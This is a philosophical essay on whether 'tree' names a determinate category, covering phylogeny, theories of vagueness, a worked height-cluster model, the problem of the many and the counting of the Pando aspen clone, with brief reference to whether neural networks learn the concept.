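# Whether the word "tree" refers to a determinate thing

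## The argument that "tree" names nothing definite

"Tree" is an everyday English word for a tall perennial plant with a woody trunk. Speakers learn it in early childhood and readily apply it to oaks, pines and apple trees. But botanists have no definition that determines whether every plant is a tree, and the plants people call trees do not form a separate branch of plant evolution. Philosophers use such cases to raise the old question of whether a general word refers to a division that already exists in the world or to one that people make for convenience. Researchers studying whether artificial neural networks sort the world as people do have recently taken up the same question, using trees as one of their examples.

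Some writers conclude that "tree" is a useful but arbitrary way of classifying plants, while others hold that it names a real pattern with no sharp boundary. Both groups accept much the same botany but disagree about what follows from it.

1. No definition of "tree" sorts every plant into trees and non-trees.
2. The plants that people call trees have no common nature that other plants lack.
3. The best place to draw the boundary around trees changes with the scale at which someone looks and with the purpose of the classification.
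4. So "tree" corresponds only loosely to anything in the world.
5. So a mind with other senses, other data or other aims need not have the concept of a tree.

An essay in the online magazine Berfrois makes this case about definitions. A tree is a perennial plant, but so are bushes, shrubs and lianas (woody climbers), and the trunk is supposed to make the difference. But a trunk is only a long stem, and the essayist finds no way to fix the meaning of "long" except by convention. Height and woodiness also come in degrees, so a definition that relies on them has the same problem, and acorns, saplings and logs raise further difficulties. Stipulating a minimum height in metres would sort every plant, but another figure would do as well, so the premise has to mean that no definition sorts every case without stipulation.

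Most of the evidence against a common nature concerns ancestry. In *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2021) observed that trees are scattered among other plants across the evolutionary tree. Maples and mulberries are trees, while nettles and strawberries are not. Yet either the common ancestor of maples and mulberries was not a tree, or the common ancestor of nettles and strawberries was. Either way, the tree form did not evolve just once and then persist in every descendant. The essayist in Berfrois compares trees to long-legged animals, which exist even though no taxon includes giraffes and Japanese spider crabs but excludes hyraxes, which are small short-legged mammals. The premise that trees share no common nature is broader than this evidence, however, because a common nature might consist in something other than common descent.

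The dependence on purpose is easiest to see with "fruit". In a comment on eukaryote's essay, gjm pointed out that botanists count corn kernels as fruit but not rhubarb, that cooks do the reverse, and that each usage may be the best one for the people who have it. We can treat each plant as a point in a space, with dimensions for height, woodiness and facts about ancestry, and treat a word as covering a region of that space. A good region keeps messages short and the listener's errors small. Both the length and the errors depend on how we measure size and distance in the space, and so on how much a difference in height weighs against a difference in ancestry. The plants don't determine those weights, gjm argued. People choose them, and sensible people choose them according to what they care about. A timber merchant might give the trunk a lot of weight and a student of evolution hardly any.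 Scale matters too, since someone who maps forests from the air may count a different number of trees in a grove than someone who digs up roots.

The intermediate conclusion, that "tree" corresponds only loosely to anything, is harder to interpret. Writers tend to use the word "arbitrary" for this, but they don't all mean the same thing. When eukaryote called human categories a little arbitrary, it meant that people use discretion at the edges, as between trees and shrubs; eukaryote still insisted that trees are a meaningful category. Zack M. Davis, another commenter, took "arbitrary" to mean resting on no objective distinction, and preferred "fuzzy". He described an algorithm that groups data by similarity and might give a plant a membership of 0.66 among trees and 0.34 among shrubs (he invented the figures). The plant is a mixed case, but the numbers follow strictly from the data and the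 procedure. gjm replied that the procedure can give different answers from different starting points, and that somebody must first decide how to represent the plants as points in a space.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) has a more useful set of contrasts. Grouping all samples of zinc together is a natural classification. Grouping cars manufactured in Germany reflects human interests but isn't arbitrary. Grouping Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar is arbitrary. Neither eukaryote nor Davis thinks the grouping of trees is arbitrary in that way. It remains open how far trees resemble zinc and how far they resemble German cars.

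The final step of the argument concerns other minds. If the concept of a tree depends a good deal on human eyesight, human size and the human need for timber and shade, then a creature or machine without these might use entirely different concepts. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) had drawn the opposite conclusion. Certain neural networks, trained without labels to predict their data, had a simple internal counterpart of "tree", such as the activity of one neuron or a few together. Wentworth saw the same thing across a fair variety of network designs and datasets, and inferred that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of a system that many different learners would arrive at because it contains the information about the system that matters at a distance. If he is right, this step fails for a wide class of minds, even if everything the sceptic says about definitions and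 ancestry is true.

### Word, concept and extension

English speakers use the same four letters, "tree", for a word, a concept and an extension. The word belongs to English, and French has a different one, *arbre*. The concept is what a mind or a model uses to group things and draw inferences about them. For example, a walker who has the concept and sees a trunk in fog expects branches above and roots below. The extension is the set of things to which the word applies, including individual oaks and pines. In *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle*, Hampton (2015) places words, thoughts and things at the corners of a triangle, adapted from a 1923 book by C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards, and argues that a concept gets its content from more than one corner.

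Hampton objects to dropping the third item and letting a word mean whatever the speaker has in mind, because people would then never be mistaken. His example is the belief that snakes are slimy, but the point applies equally to trees. A child might think that all trees drop their leaves in winter. If her beliefs fixed what "tree" means for her, a pine would not be a tree in her sense, and a forester who corrected her would be changing the subject. It is more natural to say that the extension of "tree" already includes pines and that she has a false belief about it. Hampton acknowledges that this answer assumes there is a real class of things to be wrong about, which the sceptic disputes in the case of trees.

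A person can also have a concept without knowing exactly which things it covers. In the 1970s the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people what they understood by words such as "chair" and "trout", and they listed descriptive properties. Hampton concludes that people represent the middle of a class and leave its edge vague, much as one might explain where London is by naming Trafalgar Square and giving the city's rough size. A person's concept of a tree could then describe an oak very well without settling whether a tall shrub is a tree.

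How people name things can also differ from how they conceive of them. Hampton reports an experiment by Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999), who showed photographs of bottles, jars, boxes and cartons to speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish. Speakers of the three languages largely agreed on how similar the objects were, with correlations above 0.9, but they grouped them under quite different names, with correlations of only 0.35 to 0.55. Within a single language, naming and categorization may match closely. Hampton and Danièle Dubois asked one group of French students whether items such as chemistry, dentistry and literature belong to a category such as the sciences, and asked another group whether they would spontaneously use the category's name for those items. The two sets of answers matched almost perfectly. Household containers are artefacts, whose names partly reflect how the objects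 have changed over time, so names for plants may not behave in the same way.

A mind could also have the concept of a tree without having a word for it. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, a dialogue about natural abstraction, one speaker says the other believes that much or most human thinking uses nonlinguistic concepts.

The numbered argument has a gap that becomes clear when we distinguish word, concept and extension. The premise about definitions concerns the word and its extension, and the premise about a common nature concerns the plants themselves, but the conclusion about other minds concerns the concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* guards against confusing concepts with things by using "category" for the concept and "kind" for the things. Facts about plants surely have some bearing on which concepts a mind will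 form, but the argument has no premise connecting the two, and anyone who defends it has to supply one.

### Five senses of "determinate"

Someone who calls "tree" indeterminate may be denying that trees have a sharp boundary, that they have an underlying unity, that the category is independent of anyone's purpose, that the word has a single referent, or that the people who use it agree.

A category has a sharp boundary if it has no borderline cases, which are things to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, calls a concept vague when its category has no clearly defined boundary. He notes that there is arguably no exact height at which a man becomes tall, so tall men do not form a well-defined set. Diggle (2000), in *Vagueness*, examines Gottlob Frege's argument that a vague concept is not really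 a concept, just as a vague area is not really an area. "Tree" fails by that standard, but so do "red", "bald" and "chair". Sainsbury (1996), in *Concepts without boundaries*, accepts vague concepts but denies that they define sets. On his view there is no set of humans, and by parity there would be no set of trees, although a great many things are trees. If he is right, it is an idealisation to speak of the extension of "tree", meaning the set of things the word applies to. Vagueness need not make a word useless, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes recent joint work by philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists on how expressions without determinate boundaries convey information.

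Philosophers use "underlying unity" to mean something that the members of a category share and that explains their other similarities. A single common property isn't enough. White things share their whiteness but, as John Stuart Mill remarked, don't form a kind. Outward resemblance isn't enough either, since two distinct minerals are both called jade. The requirement is close to the one for a natural kind, a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of those who classify. Someone who has examined a few members of a natural kind should be able to predict a good deal about the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether a natural kind must also have a sharp boundary. Brian Ellis holds that it must, as with chlorine, which has seventeen protons, and argon, which has eighteen. If one kind changed smoothly into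 another, he argues, people and not nature would be drawing the line. A reader who accepts Ellis's condition will count every doubtful shrub as evidence that trees are not a natural kind, while one who rejects it can treat boundary and unity as separate matters.

A category is purpose-relative if its best boundary depends on what the classification is for, and independent of purpose if it does not. Conventionalists deny that any human classification has a privileged basis in nature, so they give the botanist's groupings no higher standing than the cook's. John Dupré agrees that interests guide classification but calls himself a realist. He thinks the world contains countless real groupings that cut across one another, and that a person's interests only select among them. For example, the lilies of common sense include calla lilies, which lie outside the botanical genus *Lilium*, and he considers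 both groupings legitimate. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, doubts that an account of kinds can rely so heavily on human interests and remain realist. He describes a recent shift among philosophers towards making the usefulness of categories for human inquiry central to what kinds are, and argues that this fits conventionalism but not traditional realism. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds*, adds environmental, ethical and political aims to the scientific ones and wants philosophers to give up the term "natural kind".

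A word has a single referent if the facts about its use settle which thing, or which class of things, it refers to. According to the thesis of the indeterminacy of reference, all those facts together leave the answer open. *Vague Intensions*, a chapter on the logic of vague predicates, models a vague word as related to many extensions, a core set and a series of larger sets that each contain the one before. For "tree", the core might contain oaks and pines, a larger set might add palms, and a still larger one the taller shrubs. In this model, a vague word lacks both a single referent and a sharp boundary. But a word could also lack a single referent because speakers' use of it fit two classes equally well, even if each class had a sharp boundary.

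Agreement among users is the easiest of the five to measure, by showing people the same plants and comparing what they call them. For some words, agreement is the only standard of correctness. There is no theory of beige things that could correct speakers, so Hampton argues that using "beige" correctly means using it in a way most speakers would accept. It is less clear what agreement shows about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives two possible explanations for why separate cultures sometimes classify things alike. They may have found objective categories, or they may share a cognitive make-up that makes certain groupings stand out. If the cognitive explanation is right, even universal human agreement about trees would be no reason to expect a differently built mind to agree.

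A category can pass one of these tests and fail another. Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints that can have over a hundred different causes, so it has very little underlying unity. Doctors nonetheless agree about when to apply the word, and Hampton observes that they could not all turn out to have been using it incorrectly. Malaria has a single cause, infection by the *Plasmodium* parasite, and a patient with the symptoms but not the parasite does not have malaria.

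"Tree" may likewise pass some tests and fail others. It makes sense to judge the five in turn, starting with the boundary, and to leave the step to trained models for last. A model might group the same plants together as people do and still differ from them over where the group ends or what the grouping is for.

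## Vagueness: plants at the edge of the category

In 2020 Charlie Steiner and John Wentworth, who both write about whether machines can learn human concepts, argued online about how precise the concept of a tree is. They were mainly interested in human values and used trees as a simpler case. Wentworth first argued that if a group of people had lost contact with the rest of humanity long ago and lived among trees, they would still have a word for trees, and it would match ours fairly well. A child learns such a word from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out everything else it could mean, so the child must have grouped trees together before hearing the word.

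Steiner replied by asking whether an acorn or a seedling is a tree, and whether it matters if the acorn sprouted in the ground or in a plastic bag. He also asked about a dead tree that has fallen over, a big log, and the same log with its bark stripped off. He suspected that some culture would disagree with Wentworth about at least two of these cases, and that Wentworth's own answers would change with the context. He accepted that trees exist and that a clever algorithm would find a cluster roughly matching the word, but doubted that a machine looking for the one true definition of a tree would find it.

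People behave this way with other words. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1978 that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that the same person gives inconsistent answers. Steiner's list is also harder than a single doubtful case because several features vary across it. An acorn differs from an oak in age and size, while a stripped log has lost its roots, branches and bark. To settle every case, a speaker would have to decide which features matter, how much each one counts, and how much of a feature is enough. Arthur Burks called this "combination vagueness" in 1946. But the philosophical problem arises even with one feature, and height is the easiest to work with.

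### A sorites argument about height

A sorites argument moves in many tiny steps from a clear case of a category to something clearly outside it. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the items must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, and neighbours must differ only slightly. The word must be true of the first item and false of the last.

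Imagine a row of woody plants, all fully grown and alike except in height. The first is 20 m tall, each plant after it is 1 cm shorter than the one before, and the last is 20 cm tall.

1. The plant that is 20 m tall is a tree.
2. If any plant in the row is a tree, then the next plant, which is 1 cm shorter, is also a tree.
3. So the plant that is 19.99 m tall is a tree.
4. So the plant that is 19.98 m tall is a tree.
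5. And so, after 1,980 steps of this kind, the plant that is 20 cm tall is a tree.

The conclusion is false, since a fully grown woody plant of 20 cm is a small shrub. (The row includes only fully grown plants because some people would call an oak a tree at any height, even as a seedling.) Premise 2 seems right because nobody would change their mind about whether a plant is a tree over a single centimetre. Philosophers call this feature of vague words tolerance. The argument works equally well in reverse. If the 20 cm plant is not a tree, and a centimetre never makes a difference, the 20 m plant is not a tree either.

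One response is to reject premise 2, and George Boolos gave an independent reason for doing so. A premise of this form directly implies that if the tallest plant is a tree then the shortest one is too, which is absurd. But rejecting the premise means accepting that, somewhere in a row that begins with a tree and ends with a shrub, a tree stands next to a plant that is not a tree, and nobody can say where. A botanist who walked along the row judging every plant would have to change her answer at some point, and she would have no good reason to change it there rather than a centimetre later.

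Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell avoided the problem by denying that logic applies to vague words. Few philosophers now find that satisfactory, because people constantly reason with such words and mostly reason well. More commonly, philosophers say that premise 2 is less than fully true and explain why it seemed true.

### What three theories say about a 4 m plant

Epistemicists hold that "tree" has an exact boundary and that nobody can find it. On this view, a 4 m plant in the row either is a tree or is not, and it seems doubtful only because we don't know which. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the view, thinks that speakers fix the boundary through all their dispositions to use the word. He explains our ignorance by the margin for error that inexact knowledge requires. Suppose the boundary is at 3.9 m, and a botanist's feel for the word is reliable only to within 20 cm. If she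 calls the 4 m plant a tree, she is right. But the same habits could easily lead her to call a 3.8 m plant a tree, which would be wrong. She is therefore right about the 4 m plant by luck, and doesn't know that it is a tree.

The main objection is that it is hard to see how speakers' use of "tree" could fix its boundary to the centimetre. The relevant facts include what every speaker would say about every plant. Nobody could collect them all, and nobody knows the rule that turns them into a height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we couldn't recognise the rule if we found it, since we could check it only by seeing whether it gave the right boundary. Hartry Field raises a different difficulty, that nobody could rationally fear having just crossed an exact line into old age. Similarly, it would be strange for a gardener to worry that her holly turned into a tree last Tuesday,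 and the strangeness is hard to explain if there was a day when it did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* sets out an epistemicist reply based on betting. Suppose someone bets, for each of the 1,980 neighbouring pairs in the row, that the boundary does not fall between them. The row starts with a tree and ends with a shrub, so one of the bets must lose, and the bettor ought to give each pair some small probability of containing the boundary. This argument assumes that some particular bet loses, which the critics deny.

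If epistemicists are right, plants divide exactly into trees and non-trees, although nobody could state the division as a definition. The sceptic's first premise would then show less than it seems to. But the boundary would still depend on how English speakers happen to use the word, so it would not help to show that trees are a natural kind.

Supervaluationists think that speakers have left a range of acceptable boundaries for "tree" without settling on one. Each way of making the word precise is called a sharpening. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, and false if it is false on every one. Suppose any cut-off between 3 m and 6 m is acceptable. Then the sentence "this is a tree" is true of the 20 m plant and false of the 1 m plant. It is neither true nor false of the 4 m plant, which is a tree with a cut-off of 3.5 m but not with one of 5 m. Fine's *Vagueness,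 Truth and Logic* defends this view by arguing that making a sentence more precise should preserve its truth-value. Since we could sharpen "tree" to make the sentence about the 4 m plant true or to make it false, the sentence had neither value to begin with.

It is still true that the 4 m plant is either a tree or not a tree, because every cut-off puts it on one side or the other. It is also true that if the 4 m plant is a tree, so is the 5 m plant, because no cut-off includes the shorter plant and excludes the taller one. Premise 2 is false whichever cut-off is chosen, because each one separates some pair of neighbours.

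This way of rejecting premise 2 leads to the main objection. Every sharpening puts the cut-off between two neighbours, so on every sharpening some tree in the row stands next to a plant that is not a tree. By the supervaluationist's own standard, it is therefore true that there is such a pair, even though no sentence that names a particular pair is true. When critics press the point, supervaluationists explain that they don't really mean there is a sharp threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports a suspicion that this comes close to Peter Unger's former view that vague words such as "child", however useful, strictly apply to nothing. On that view, there would be no trees. Supervaluationists can reply that "there are trees" is true on every sharpening, but their critics will ask whether that is enough, since "there is a sharp threshold" is also true on every sharpening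 and supervaluationists say they don't really mean it.

The range of acceptable cut-offs raises a further problem. If the range has sharp limits, so that 3 m is acceptable and 2.99 m is not, the theory has replaced one sharp line with two. If the limits are vague, some plants are borderline cases of being borderline, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, and the definition of truth becomes vague as well. Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that Rosanna Keefe's version of supervaluationism can't accommodate higher-order vagueness, and prefers fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees.

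Nicholas Smith also argues that any adequate account of vagueness needs degrees of truth. Suppose "This is a tree" is fully false of plants up to 2 m tall, fully true of plants from 6 m, and steadily truer in between. A 4 m plant is then a tree to degree 0.5, and each centimetre less of height within that range lowers the degree by 0.0025. On a common rule, an "if–then" sentence falls short of full truth by however much its second part is less true than its first. Each step of the sorites argument in this range is therefore true to degree 0.9975, which is easy to mistake for 1, but over 400 steps the losses add up to the difference between full truth and full falsehood.

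Critics complain that these figures are too exact. If it was implausible that English speakers had fixed one boundary at 3.9 m, it is no more plausible that they have made "the 4 m plant is a tree" true to degree 0.5 rather than 0.49. Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." A defender can compare the numbers to a polygon, which isn't a circle but gets closer to one as we add sides. That seems a fair defence of the numbers as a model, but it leaves open what they model.

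Compound sentences also pose a problem. The standard rules give an "and" sentence the value of its less true part and an "or" sentence the value of its truer part, so it would be half true that the 4 m plant is a tree and is not a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* cites experiments that make this result more plausible. They suggest that people accept contradictory descriptions of borderline cases about as readily as they say that neither description fits. Hedging with "or" is harder to explain. If the plant is a tree to degree 0.5 and a shrub to degree 0.5, then "it is a tree or a shrub" also has the value 0.5, but a careful speaker who wouldn't assert either half would be happy to assert the whole.

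All three theories would apply equally well to a pointless word. If someone coined a word for woody plants roughly 7 to 9 m tall, it might have an unknown boundary, a range of acceptable boundaries or a smooth scale of truth, just as "tree" might. We therefore can't use a theory of vagueness to decide whether "tree" matches anything in the world that the pointless word doesn't. Wentworth's answer to Steiner addresses that question.

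### A precise cluster with unclear edges

Wentworth thought that Steiner had asked the wrong questions. He replied that a cluster can be precisely defined even if many items are hard to classify. He gave the example of a data set modelled as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 3.55 and variance 2.08. Those two numbers specify the curve completely, though some points at its edge may be ambiguous because they could equally have come from a neighbouring cluster. Being precise about the cluster means getting the mean and variance right, which doesn't require classifying every point.

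He took the same view of trees. On his account, a person has a generative model of trees, a description of how observations of trees arise that is exact enough to imply how probable each observation is. The concept refers to that model, and if the person's mind is working properly, the model matches a pattern in the world. The model may be exact and still leave it unclear whether the stripped log is a tree. This also gives him a reason to reject the pointless word for plants of 7 to 9 m, because plants need not cluster in that range.

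Steiner objected that Wentworth was assuming there was a single concept to be precise about. Suppose someone calls logs trees in one context and denies that they are trees in another. Wentworth would say this person has one concept, of which logs are doubtful examples. Steiner thought we could just as well say the person is using two related concepts, or leave concepts out and say the person chooses what to say about trees according to the situation.

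Wentworth replied that the concept's use in prediction supports treating it as one concept. If we can learn general facts about trees by examining a few of them, then "tree" corresponds to a real pattern. Logs fit that pattern to the extent that we can learn about trees by examining them. A learner with separate notions for saplings and logs would miss the chance to learn about one from the other, and would make worse predictions. If it does learn about saplings from logs, Wentworth argued, it isn't really treating the word as having two referents. He admitted that the truth is probably not quite that simple.

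This is a good reason to keep logs and saplings connected, but it doesn't show that one concept covers both. We can learn about cows by examining milk, but milk is not a cow. A forester can count the rings of an oak log and infer how fast oak saplings grow, but she could do that with separate concepts for living trees and timber, as long as she knew that timber comes from trees. Other facts about one don't apply to the other. A log takes up no water, and a seedling can't be sawn into planks. So Wentworth's test probably gives different results for different parts of Steiner's list, with the fallen tree closer to the standing one than the stripped log is.

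The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which the possible meanings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". The two meanings of "bat", the animal and the baseball bat, are much further apart. Steiner's two concepts seem to fall in between. One includes saplings and the other includes logs, which is a much bigger difference than a centimetre of height, but they share most of their clear cases.

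The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker can settle an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended, but can't settle a borderline case that way. If a forester calls a 4 m hawthorn a tree and then learns that it is a borderline case, she should become less confident. If she learns only that linguists also use "tree" for a kind of diagram, she has no reason to take anything back. Words such as "too" and "another" provide a further test because they hold the meaning fixed across a sentence. "One tree was standing and another lay across the road" sounds ordinary, so a single meaning of "tree" seems to cover both standing and fallen trees. "One tree was growing by the gate and another was on the workbench, stripped and squared" sounds much worse. These tests support Wentworth about the fallen tree, but give Steiner a stronger case about the log. However,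 they concern the English word, and a person might use one word for two concepts.

### Two curves for height

An example with invented figures helps show how far Wentworth's point goes. Suppose a region has equal numbers of shrubs and trees, with a median height of 1.5 m for the shrubs and 12 m for the trees. The natural logarithm of height is normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of the trees are then between 7.3 m and 19.8 m tall, and about two thirds of the shrubs are between 0.9 m and 2.5 m.

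We now measure a plant and ask how probable it is that it came from the group of trees. Because the two groups are equally common, the odds are simply the height of the tree curve at that point divided by the height of the shrub curve. Because the two curves have the same spread, most of the terms cancel, and the natural logarithm of the odds for a plant of height *h* in metres is

ln(odds) = [(ln 12 − ln 1.5) / 0.5²] × ln(*h* / 4.24) = 8.32 × ln(*h* / 4.24).

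The curves cross at 4.24 m, which is the square root of 1.5 × 12. A plant of that height is equally likely to be a tree or a shrub. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability:

| Height of plant | Probability that it is a tree |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.002 |
| 3 m | 0.05 |
| 4 m | 0.38 |
| 5 m | 0.80 |
| 6 m | 0.95 |
| 12 m | over 0.999 |

Only about 8% of the plants are between 3 m and 6 m tall, so most plants are easy to classify. If we called everything above 4.24 m a tree, we would misclassify about 2% of them.

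The example supports Wentworth's main claim. If we measured 10,000 trees, we would know their median height to within about 6 cm, and measuring more would improve the estimate. But the 4 m plant would remain a doubtful case, because its probability would settle at 0.38 however well we knew the two curves. So doubtful cases are not evidence that anyone has described the clusters badly.

The connection between the 0.38 and vagueness is less clear. The example assumes that every plant came from one of two groups, so there is a fact about which group the 4 m plant came from, and the number measures our ignorance of it. This resembles epistemicism, except that the hidden fact is the plant's group and not the location of a boundary. There may be no such hidden fact about real borderline plants. We also cannot simply reinterpret the 0.38 as a degree of truth, because degrees of truth and probabilities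 combine differently. In the example, the 4 m plant is certain to be a tree or a shrub, and probability correctly gives that statement a value of 1, while the standard rules for degrees of truth would give it only 0.62.

Émile Borel, a mathematician who wrote about the heap in 1907, used probability in another way. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's version of his idea, the threshold for a word varies. For "tall", it might follow a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm then exceeds the threshold with probability 0.84, and plotting this probability against height gives a smooth S-shaped curve. The two groups of plants also produce an S-shaped curve, but Borel's doesn't depend on there being groups. It would look the same if plants of every height were equally common. So if people gradually stop saying "tree" as plants get shorter,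 that alone doesn't show that plants form two clusters.

The probabilities in this example also depend on which variables we choose. Suppose that four fifths of the trees have a single stem but only one fifth of the shrubs do, and that this is independent of height within each group. A 4 m plant has a probability of 0.38 of being a tree on height alone, but 0.71 if it has one stem and 0.13 if it has several. Height alone also gives a 20 m bamboo a probability above 0.9999, although few people would call it a tree. The formula assumes that every plant belongs to one of the two groups, so it cannot show that a plant might belong in neither.

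The classification also depends on the shape of the curves. If we gave the trees a standard deviation of 0.8 and left the shrubs at 0.5, the crossing would move to 3.65 m, and the 4 m plant would be classified as a tree instead of a shrub, with a probability of 0.63. The curves would also cross a second time, at about 4 cm. The model would classify plants below that height as trees, because the wider curve is higher at both extremes. The use of logarithms matters too. Redrawing the same two curves in metres would not move the crossing, but if we had assumed bell curves of equal spread in metres, centred on 1.5 m and 12 m, they would have crossed at 6.75 m. Logarithms are the more sensible choice, since a bell curve in metres that was wide enough for trees would give some shrubs a negative height.

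Even the proportions make a difference. On a heath with nine shrubs for every tree, the crossing would be at 5.5 m and the 4 m plant would have a probability of only 0.06. Nothing about the plant would have changed, and neither would the median or the spread of either group. This is another reason not to treat the probability as a degree to which the plant is a tree. (The best cut-off also depends on which mistakes matter most to the person classifying.)

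Another commenter in the 2020 exchange made a more general version of these criticisms. Like gjm, the commenter argued that somebody must first choose how to represent the plants, and that every such choice involves some simplification. The commenter conceded that a sufficiently flexible combination of bell curves can match any distribution given unlimited data, but nobody has unlimited data. The commenter concluded that a category can be well defined without allowing perfect classification, but it can't be perfectly defined.

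Wentworth answered that the concept should refer to the pattern in the world and not to anyone's approximate model of it. As people learn, they revise their models towards that pattern. This is convincing about the shape of the curves, because more measurements would show whether trees vary more than shrubs. It is less convincing about the choice of variables, since measuring more heights would never give a learner a reason to start counting stems. Wentworth expected many different learning algorithms to reach the same patterns over time because they learn from the same universe. Steiner pointed out that learners with limited data may group things differently if they start from different assumptions.

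The example also assumed from the outset that there were two groups. Someone who measured the plants without knowing which were trees would have to find the groups from the heights alone. With medians of 1.5 m and 12 m this would be easy, because a graph of the heights on a logarithmic scale would have two separate humps. But two equally common bell curves with the same spread merge into one hump if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, which would happen here if the median tree were shorter than about 4.1 m. The formula would still give every plant a probability of being a tree, but the heights would no longer show an obvious gap between trees and shrubs, and a learner would need other properties to tell them apart.

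## Scale: where one tree ends and another begins

Someone can be sure that an oak is a tree without being able to say exactly which matter belongs to it. An old oak has loose flakes of bark, dead leaves about to drop, and some surface cells that are neither clearly part of it nor clearly separate from it. Even if there were only twenty such cells, there would be 2²⁰, or just over a million, ways to choose which ones to count as part of the oak. Each choice gives a collection of cells that looks like an oak, and nothing seems to make one of these collections the oak rather than another.

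Philosophers call this the problem of the many, after Peter Unger's *The problem of the many* (1980), which used clouds as its main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* breaks the puzzle into eight claims. For the oak, they are:

1. Many different collections of cells have an equally good claim to make up the oak.
2. There is at least one tree in the field.
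3. There is at most one tree in the field.
4. The cells in each of these collections make up an object.
5. Different collections make up different objects.
6. If two different objects in the field are both trees, the field contains at least two trees.
7. If one of these objects is a tree, they all are.
8. Every tree consists of some collection of cells.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. Claims 2 and 8 imply that some collection of cells makes up a tree. Claim 1 implies that there is another collection that differs from it by a cell or two. This second collection also makes up an object (claim 4), which is different from the first tree (claim 5) and is also a tree (claim 7). So there are at least two trees in the field (claim 6), which contradicts claim 3.

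Unger rejected claim 2 and concluded that there are no clouds. The same reasoning implies that there are no trees. Ned Markosian rejects claim 4. In his view, only one of the collections makes up an object, and no deeper fact explains why that one does. Terence Horgan finds it incredible that the world should contain so many separate, unexplained facts of this kind.

Claim 7 is also open to doubt. Unger supported it by saying that anything minutely different from a typical cloud is itself a cloud. But Hud Hudson pointed out that a cloud together with one droplet from a bathtub is not a cloud. Likewise, the oak together with one cell of a beech a mile away is not a tree. Unger's better argument was that if exactly one collection is the tree, something must select it, and neither the plant nor the way people use the word seems to do so.

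### Lewis's two replies

David Lewis offered two solutions in "Many, but Almost One" (1993). One is to accept that every candidate is a tree but still count them as one, because any two share nearly all their cells and people ordinarily count almost identical things as one. Lewis had earlier given the example of an infirm man who asks how many roads he must cross. If two roads merge briefly and he can cross there, the helpful answer is one. Hawley, in *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent*, has concerns about this idea of partial identity, but thinks Lewis needed it to answer the charge that he believed in far too many things.

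Hudson objects that people can also count by strict identity, and that there still seems to be one cloud when they do. Trees raise a more serious difficulty, because the candidates may differ greatly from each other. Suppose two trunks rise a metre apart from joined roots, and one person calls them one tree while another calls them two. The candidates are the left trunk with its roots, the right trunk with its roots, and the whole plant. No two of these are almost identical, so if all three are trees, Lewis's method gives three trees, an answer nobody would give.

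In *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, López de Sa defends the almost-identity reply and relies on another of Lewis's suggestions, that people count things as distinct only if they don't overlap. "There is exactly one tree" then means that there is a tree and no tree is wholly separate from it. This rules out the answer three but allows both one and two. The whole plant overlaps each half, so "there is exactly one tree" is true. The halves don't overlap each other and no tree is separate from both, so "there are exactly two trees" is also true.

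Lewis's other reply rejects claim 7 and uses supervaluation. Every acceptable way of making "tree" precise picks out exactly one of the million candidates. So it is true that there is one tree in the field, although it isn't true of any particular candidate that it is the tree. Lewis compared this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse.

Neil McKinnon and Thomas Sattig object that if something is a mountain, there should be a reason why it is one and a nearly identical mass of rock is not. The same goes for trees, but on each sharpening the choice is arbitrary. Lewis answers that we needn't apply the supervaluationist rule to every statement. When people say it isn't arbitrary which things are trees, they can mean there is a good reason why some sharpenings are acceptable and others aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the limit of what is acceptable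 will probably be somewhat arbitrary too.

The puzzle gives no special reason to doubt trees, because people also have cells that are coming loose. The plant with two trunks is a better case for the sceptic, since the disagreement is about something much larger than a few cells.

### Counting Pando

Pando is a quaking aspen in Fishlake National Forest in Utah. Aspens send up new trunks from their roots, so one seed can produce a whole grove. Botanists call each trunk a ramet, and everything that grew from one seed a genet or clone. Discover's *The Trembling Giant*, whose authors named Pando, counted 47,000 trunks as one individual. The usual figure is still 47,000, although Science Friday's *Pando, One Of Earth's Largest Living Organisms* traces it to a 1976 estimate.

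Counting each genotype as one tree reduces the stand's tens of thousands of trunks to a few dozen trees. In *"Pando" lives*, DeWoody, Rowe and colleagues (2008) sampled 209 trunks on a 50-metre grid and compared them at seven places in the genome. They found one genetic individual covering about 43.6 hectares, and 40 other genotypes next to it. Utah State University's *Genetic Issues and Pando* reports 52 other clones in the same stand, most of them less than 50 metres across.

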